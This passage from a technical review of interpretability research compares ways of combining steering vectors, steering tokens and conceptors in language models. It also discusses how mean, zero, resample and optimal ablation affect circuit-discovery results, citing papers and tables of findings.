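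Strict requirements are harder to combine. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) asked for answers with two properties that a program can check, such as being in Spanish and 10 to 50 words long, or being in capital letters and three sentences long. They compared contrastive activation addition with written instructions and with tokens trained to have the same effect as an instruction. They also trained a token that stands for "and". In the table, familiar pairs were used to train the "and" token, while the other pairs include at least one property that was not used in its training.

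| Method in Qwen3-8B | Familiar pairs | Pairs with a new property |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Written instructions | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| Trained tokens placed side by side | 81.3% | 62.1% |
| Trained tokens joined by the trained "and" | 90.9% | 76.9% |

(The figures give the share of answers that met both requirements.)

Activation addition may have failed for reasons other than combining vectors. Its few correct answers had an average quality of only 1.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Radevski and colleagues cite earlier work in which even single vectors were much worse than instructions at meeting such requirements. A direction is also poorly suited to a word limit, because moving along a direction for brevity keeps shortening answers and can make them too short for a range such as "50 to 70 words".

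Trained tokens don't have to be added or averaged, because each one has its own position in the prompt and the model's attention heads can attend to it separately. Even so, the tokens worked considerably better with the trained "and" between them than side by side, so the model still needed some help to apply both.

### Composers, pictures and personas

Musical styles seem well suited to blending, since a piece can plausibly have Debussy's harmonies and Mozart's phrasing. In *Composer Vector*, Jiang, Yao and colleagues (2026) worked with two language models that write music in a text notation. For each composer, they averaged the activations of prompts containing the composer's name and a piece. As a model wrote, they added a weighted sum of these averages to its activation, then rescaled the result to the activation's original norm. They left the activation unchanged at bar lines and other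 formatting symbols to keep the notation valid.

The method clearly had an effect with one composer at a time. When ChatMusician was prompted for Schumann but given Bach's vector, the average probability a classifier assigned to Bach rose from 29.5% to 57.0%. For pairs such as Debussy and Mozart, increasing one composer's weight raised the classifier's probability for that composer and lowered it for the other. Jiang and colleagues describe this as continuous interpolation between styles.

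The opposite trends show that the weights control which composer the music resembles, but they would look the same if the model wrote some pieces in Debussy's style and others in Mozart's. If the classifier divides a total of 100% among composers, a gain for one also lowers the combined share of the others. A piece in a blended style might get a low probability for both, because the classifier learned from music by single composers. Testing for a blend would require looking for features of both composers within individual pieces.

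Another kind of combination averages two vectors for the same concept. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, studied models that produce both text and pictures with one network. They computed one mean difference from 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and another from 100 pairs of edited pictures. Vectors from one medium also worked in the other. In the middle layers of a model called UniAR, picture vectors had 74% of the effect on text that text vectors had, and text vectors had 84% of the effect on pictures that picture vectors had.

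The averages used to compute these vectors would be much harder to combine. In UniAR, the average activation for happy pictures is more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences, so an average over happy pictures and happy sentences together would lie between two separate regions. Subtracting the sad average from the happy one within each medium removes this gap, and the two resulting vectors have a cosine of 0.47.

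If each vector were an imperfect estimate of one shared direction, with independent errors, averaging the two should give a better estimate. Zeng and colleagues tested this on text, using a score that would be 1 if a judge recognized the concept at every steering strength:

| Vector | Score |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.56 |
| 75% text, 25% pictures | 0.58 |
| 50% text, 50% pictures | 0.55 |
| 25% text, 75% pictures | 0.49 |
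| Pictures only | 0.47 |
| Text averaged with a random direction | 0.50 |

They consider the difference between the best average and the text vector to be within the judge's noise, and results at other layers and for pictures were similar. A likely reason is that averaging over 100 pairs had already removed most of the random error. The remaining differences between the vectors would then be specific to each medium, and the part specific to text probably helps when steering text. The random direction lowered the score by only 0.06, so steering evidently still works when a vector contains a good deal of irrelevant material. Without that control, the even mixture's score of 0.55 might have looked like evidence that the two vectors work well together.

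The same arithmetic could be applied to a language model's persona, the character it adopts in a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that the default assistant persona of language models is linked to one direction in activation space, which appears to encode properties of the assistant and of the character types it draws on. Deliberate prompting and some ordinary conversations can push a model away from the assistant end. Any activation has a projection on this axis, so personas can be ranked along it by their similarity to the assistant. But two very different characters can have the same projection, so the projection alone does not identify a persona. The ranking also does not show that averaging the activations of two personas produces an activation that represents a persona.

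### Conceptors

All the methods so far represent a trait by one direction. A conceptor instead represents it by all the directions in which its examples vary, each with its own weight. Herbert Jaeger introduced conceptors in 2014 to control recurrent neural networks, and researchers have since applied them to language models. From N activations x₁ to x_N for a concept, one computes the matrix

R = (1/N) · Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

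which records how far the activations extend in each direction. The conceptor is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and the number α, called the aperture, controls how much the conceptor lets through. Along a direction in which R has the value r, multiplying an activation by C scales it by

g = r / (r + α⁻²).

If α is 1, directions with r = 9, 1 and 0.1 have gains of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.09. A conceptor is thus a soft projection. It shrinks a direction less the further the examples extend along it, whereas an ordinary projection keeps some directions completely and removes the others.

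Conceptors can be combined by formulas that resemble logic:

- NOT A = I − A
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

If two conceptors have the same axes, one can apply the formulas to each pair of gains:

| Gain in A / B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B | A AND NOT B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

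Combining two conceptors with AND keeps only the directions they share, so if they have none in common, almost nothing is left. By contrast, two steering vectors at right angles can be added without interfering with each other.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested these operations in Gemma-2-2B-IT. For each pair of concepts, they wrote 300 questions, each with one answer that fitted both concepts, one for each concept alone and one neutral. For political leaning and sentiment, whose main directions overlapped by 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, AND raised the probability of the answer that fitted both from 0.26 to 0.32. For opinions on abortion and on LGBTQ rights, whose main directions overlapped by 0.50, AND raised it from 0.29 to 0.34.

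Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND needs concepts that overlap, but the gain was about the same in both cases, though for political leaning and sentiment the model did not choose that answer more often. The results for AND NOT were clearer. When they kept abortion and suppressed LGBTQ rights, the probability of the answer about abortion alone rose from 0.20 to 0.27, and the probability of the answer about LGBTQ rights alone fell from 0.31 to 0.22. These figures come from the best settings for each method, so they probably overstate the effects somewhat.

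The same researchers compared using conceptors with adding vectors. They called a setting degenerate if it made texts more than twice as long as usual, which typically meant endless repetition. With conceptors, 13% of settings were degenerate when they blended the filtered activation with the original, and 38% when they replaced the original with it. With vectors, 58% of settings were degenerate when they added the plain average of the training activations, and 30% when they added a difference of averages.

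Both baselines differ from the usual mean difference. The plain average includes the large component that all activations share. For the other baseline, the researchers averaged positive and negative examples together, which cancels most of the difference between them, and then subtracted the average for random sentences. They did this because they wanted to make texts more emotional in either direction, but the comparison is weak evidence about a vector for positive sentiment.

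### What the extra directions preserve

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues also found that, for sentiment in the Gemma models, the ten main directions of the pooled examples contain at least 95% of the mean difference. They infer that a conceptor can achieve anything that adding a vector can. This does not follow, because a conceptor only scales components that an activation already has. If a neutral sentence's activation has no component along the sentiment direction, a conceptor with that direction as one of its axes cannot make the sentence positive, but adding the mean difference can.

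A conceptor can still keep information that the mean difference lacks. Suppose one set of examples is about extreme weather, half very hot and half very cold, and another is about mild weather. Both sets have the same average temperature, so subtracting their means cancels temperature. The conceptor keeps the temperature direction because the extreme examples vary so much along it.

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, describe this mathematically. If a share p of the examples is positive and a share q negative, the covariance of all of them together is

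R = pR₊ + qR₋ + pq·δδᵀ,

where R₊ and R₋ are the covariances within each group and δ is the mean difference. The mean difference is therefore only one contribution to a conceptor built from R. The others come from the variation within each group, and they matter most when this variation is large or takes a different shape in the two groups.

To measure how much this preserves, the researchers fitted conceptors on some topics and applied them to others in five models. For political stance, projecting an activation onto the mean difference kept an average of 24% of its squared length, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. A conceptor limited to its strongest direction kept 36%, and one with 20 directions kept 51.5%. Going from one direction to 20 added 15 percentage points for political stance and 13 for expressions of depression, but only 7 for sentiment, which seems to be a simpler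 concept.

Some of what the conceptors preserve may be topic or wording, so the researchers also built subspaces from neutral sentences on the same topics. For sentiment and political leaning, the subspaces built from sentences that expressed the concept preserved the contrast better than the neutral ones in all 40 comparisons. At least part of what they preserve is therefore specific to the concept.

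Conceptors also have an advantage when the aim is to strengthen whichever side a text is already on. Adding a fixed vector for positive sentiment makes positive texts more positive but negative texts less negative. The alternative is to amplify each activation's distance from the midpoint c,

h′ = h + t·C(h − c),

where t sets the strength. With 20 directions, fitted on positive and negative examples together, this strengthened a classifier's evidence for both sides in all 30 conditions. With one direction, it did so in only 10. When the researchers fitted the 20-direction conceptor on positive and neutral examples instead, it succeeded in 7.

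However, amplifying the distance only along the mean difference also strengthened both sides in all 30 conditions, though less consistently across parts of the data. The main difference from ordinary steering is therefore that the shift depends on the starting point, while the extra directions contribute less.

The conceptor's weaker directions seem to contribute even less to the text that a model writes. A language model judged whether each steered response expressed the intended side more strongly than an unsteered one. The full conceptor won 47.1% of the comparisons, its strongest direction alone won 50.1%, and adding the mean difference won 13.4%. Ties counted as failures, so a low figure does not mean that steering weakened the concept. Both versions of the conceptor did much worse than a written instruction (74.4%) and a prompt with eight examples (75.1%).

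## Replacing a component's output with its average

Mean ablation replaces the output of an attention head or a feed-forward network with its average over a dataset. The purpose is to remove something from the model's activations, whereas steering uses averages to add something. Because the average is the same for every input, it carries no information about the particular input, as the method assumes. But the later layers may still respond to it as they would to an output that represents something specific.

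### Which name comes next

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used mean ablation to study how GPT-2 small continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the model scores it above "John" in 99.3% of cases. The paper found that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads form a circuit, a part of the network that produces most of the behavior being studied. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred before, others reduce attention to that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

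The circuit was tested by ablating the attention heads outside it and leaving the feed-forward networks alone. In the full model, the correct name's score is on average 3.56 higher than the other name's. With only the circuit's heads intact, the average difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's.

The simplest way to remove a head is to set its output to zero (zero ablation). But zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. If one number in that output normally varies between 4 and 6, with an average of 5, setting it to zero moves it five times as far from the average as it normally gets. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

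Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference dataset and keeps whatever is constant, just as a mean difference keeps a nuisance difference that all pairs share. The choice of dataset therefore determines what the ablation removes. Every sentence in the task repeats a name, so averaging a head's output over those sentences would preserve any signal that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also computed a separate average for each of their 15 sentence templates, because a position that holds a name in one template may hold a verb in another.

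| Replacement | Which names occur | That a name is repeated | That a name comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | removed | removed | removed |
| Average over the task's own sentences | removed | kept | kept |
| Average over sentences with three names | removed | removed | kept |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) concludes that the choice of replacement is part of the definition of the task. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name is needed, and mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model selects between names. The paper illustrates this with a tiny transformer, compiled from a known program, that computes the share of x's among the characters so far. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its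 value with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zero removes the position information, so the connection seems essential.

### An average passed through a nonlinear step

Even with a well-chosen dataset, the average may not be neutral. Suppose a component outputs +1 or −1 equally often, and the next step keeps positive values and turns negative ones into 0, as the feed-forward networks in some models do. The next step then outputs 1 or 0 equally often, which averages 0.5. Replacing the component's output with its average, 0, makes the next step output 0 every time, as if the component had always output −1.

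In general, a function f of an average differs from the average of the function. The two are guaranteed to agree only if f is affine, meaning linear plus a constant, over the range of values the component takes. If the component output 4 or 6 instead, the same step would pass both values on unchanged, and the average input of 5 would give the average output of 5. For a smooth function of one number a with average ā, the gap is roughly

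average of f(a) − f(ā) ≈ ½ · f″(ā) · variance of a.

For a given curvature f″, the gap is largest for components whose output varies most.

Resample ablation avoids artificial values by using the component's output on another input, chosen at random. In the example, the next step then outputs 0 and 1 as often as it normally does, but it receives the wrong value half of the time. The table compares the replacements by the mean squared change they cause in the next step's output:

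| Replacement | Next step keeps only positive values | Next step is linear (output = input) |
|---|---|---|
| Average (0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value from a random input (+1 or −1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Best constant (0.5 and 0 respectively) | 0.25 | 1 |

Replacing the output with its average gives a lower error than any other constant when the next step is linear, and resampling gives twice that error. If the next step cuts off negative values, the average does no better than resampling, and a different constant gives half the error of the average.

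### The least harmful constant

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose using that best constant. If M(x) is the model's normal output for an input x, and M(x, a) its output with the component set to a, the constant is

a* = the value of a that minimizes the average of L(M(x, a), M(x)),

where the loss L measures how far the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. In practice, they start from the average and improve it by gradient descent.

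Replacing a component's output can do damage in two ways. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing supplies false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or can conflict with what other components supply. Suppose a classifier depends entirely on one component to tell apart two inputs with different labels. If that information is deleted, the classifier should give each label a probability of 50%, for a loss of about 0.69. If the other input's activation is patched in, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

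Any replacement chosen independently of the input deletes all the information the component carries about the input. The loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, so it can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above that minimum to spoofing.

They tested this on the names task in GPT-2 small, replacing each of the 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward networks in turn. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces the component's output with its output on the same sentence with different random names. This changes very little besides the names, but it requires a suitable matching sentence for every original.

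| Replacement | Average loss | Best constant's loss as a share of this loss (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.058 | 11% | 0.59 |
| Value from a random input | 0.056 | 18% | 0.83 |
| Average | 0.041 | 33% | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual | 0.030 | 89% | 1 |
| Best constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, two thirds of the damage from mean ablation came from the replacement value rather than the missing information. The average loss fell by more than 90%, so the share due to the replacement value must have been much higher for some components.

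The same was true when they replaced most of the network at once, searching for circuits that kept 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. When the best constants replaced the rest, the loss was 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with resampling. They also compared the circuit that Wang and colleagues found manually with circuits found by automated search. Under the older kinds of ablation, the search found smaller circuits with a loss 84–85% lower, which made the manual circuit look poor. With the best constants, the improvement at the same size was only 29%.

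These figures may be somewhat unfair to mean ablation. Li and Janson averaged each position over all sentence templates, which mixes words with different grammatical roles. Wang and colleagues had deliberately avoided this. The best constants were also shared between templates, but they were trained, so they could adapt to the mixture.

Li and Janson acknowledge that a constant trained to preserve the model's output could also help the model by activating a mechanism it doesn't normally use for the task, although they think this unlikely for complex tasks. The remaining loss is therefore best read as a lower bound on the component's importance. The constants also still depend on the choice of dataset. Li and Janson optimized them on the task's own sentences, all of which repeat a name, so a constant can still signal a repetition.

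### Does the choice change the conclusions?

Miller and colleagues retested the hand-built circuit and found that its score depended heavily on the method. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, and some combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The score also rose with the number of sentences in the reference dataset. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template, and by the √n rule an average of seven keeps about 38% of the independent variation in a single activation. Their average therefore still contained traces of particular names, which may partly explain why the score rose with more sentences. The circuit matched the model well on average, with an overall score of 87%, but not on many individual prompts.

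Miller and colleagues argue that a different method might have led to a different circuit and so to a different underlying algorithm, but the second doesn't necessarily follow from the first. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five Pythia models. Circuits from the same model contained different connections, even when the researchers repeated the search on the same kind of input, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the circuits computed different things. They varied the input tokens and not the replacement value, but their result shows that circuits with different connections can implement the same algorithm.

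The best constant clearly does less damage, but it isn't necessarily better for finding circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared three replacements in a search that estimates the importance of each connection from gradients. On the names task in GPT-2 small, counterfactual values scored 0.03, averages 0.29 and optimized constants 0.30, where 0 is a perfect match with the full model. The benchmark also used counterfactual values to evaluate the circuits, which favours circuits found in the same way. In a small model whose true circuit was known, averages were slightly better at identifying the right connections, with an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.77 for optimized constants and 0.73 for counterfactual values. To save computation, Mueller and colleagues trained the constants separately from the search, so the full method might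 do better.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares replacing outputs with zeros and with averages for the five attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that are most important for GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Performance on the test fell by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with averages, a difference within the variation between runs.

Zero and mean ablation may agree only because the average activations are close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports experiments on the units that respond most to grammatical errors. In Llama, Mistral and three other model families, the performance drops from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999, and the average activations were almost zero. In GPT-2, where the averages are often not close to zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Wang and colleagues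 found zero ablation noisy in GPT-2, so their warning may matter less for some newer models.

Mean ablation can also be too weak for some purposes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that practical versions of it often barely distinguished between groups of attention heads in reasoning models. The paper instead uses zero ablation, which also removes the constant part of a head's output, and treats a large drop in performance as evidence only that the model needs the head's whole output.

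Zero ablation can also give anomalous results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters by keeping one group of heads and setting the others to zero. Keeping heads rated as having almost no importance preserved the model's behaviour better (69.9) than keeping the supposed circuit (64.0). Yet removing the circuit did far more damage than removing the unimportant heads. The paper suggests that zeroing the other heads may have removed some that interfere with the task.

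### How neutral is the average for a single neuron?

Mean ablation requires no training, works on any component and doesn't need matched sentences. The main objection is that the component may never output its average, whereas resampling uses real outputs from other sentences. But Li and Janson point out that almost any replacement creates an unnatural combination, because the other components still carry information about the original input. A real output from a different sentence can conflict with that information more than an average does.

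The average is also the best constant for a squared-error loss if the later computation is linear in the component's output and the effect of that output doesn't depend on its value in a correlated way through the rest of the input. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, provide evidence that the later response can be close to linear. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true, using pairs that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the answer. The researchers set these neurons to various values v and expressed each as a dose,

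λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the neuron's values for the two statements, and Δ is its value for the other statement minus its value for the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the other statement's value.

For doses between −1 and 1, the contributions of most of the later components they examined changed roughly linearly with dose. Straight lines fitted at −1, 0 and 1 predicted the contributions at −½ and ½ with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Below −1, the response levelled off. The result covers one task and a few neurons, so it doesn't contradict the large effects that Li and Janson found when they replaced whole heads and feed-forward networks.

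The average is neutral in this sense only if it lies near the midpoint of each pair. Suppose a neuron's average is 2. If a pair has the values 3 and 1, replacing either with 2 gives a dose of 0. If the values are 2.6 and 2.4, the midpoint is 2.5, so replacing 2.6 with 2 gives a dose of −5. This pushes the neuron well past 2.4, the other statement's value, even though 2 is an ordinary value for the neuron. Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation was neutral on average over a balanced dataset but gave large doses to pairs with a small contrast.

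When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output in the names task, the score difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They called these backup heads and suspected that they arose because GPT-2's training randomly switches off parts of the network. Ahmad and colleagues instead argue that such components always oppose the main signal in proportion to its strength, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. Seven of the ten heads they could test in the names circuit followed this pattern. If this explanation is right, a small drop after mean ablation can't show that a component matters little, even when the average is perfectly neutral.
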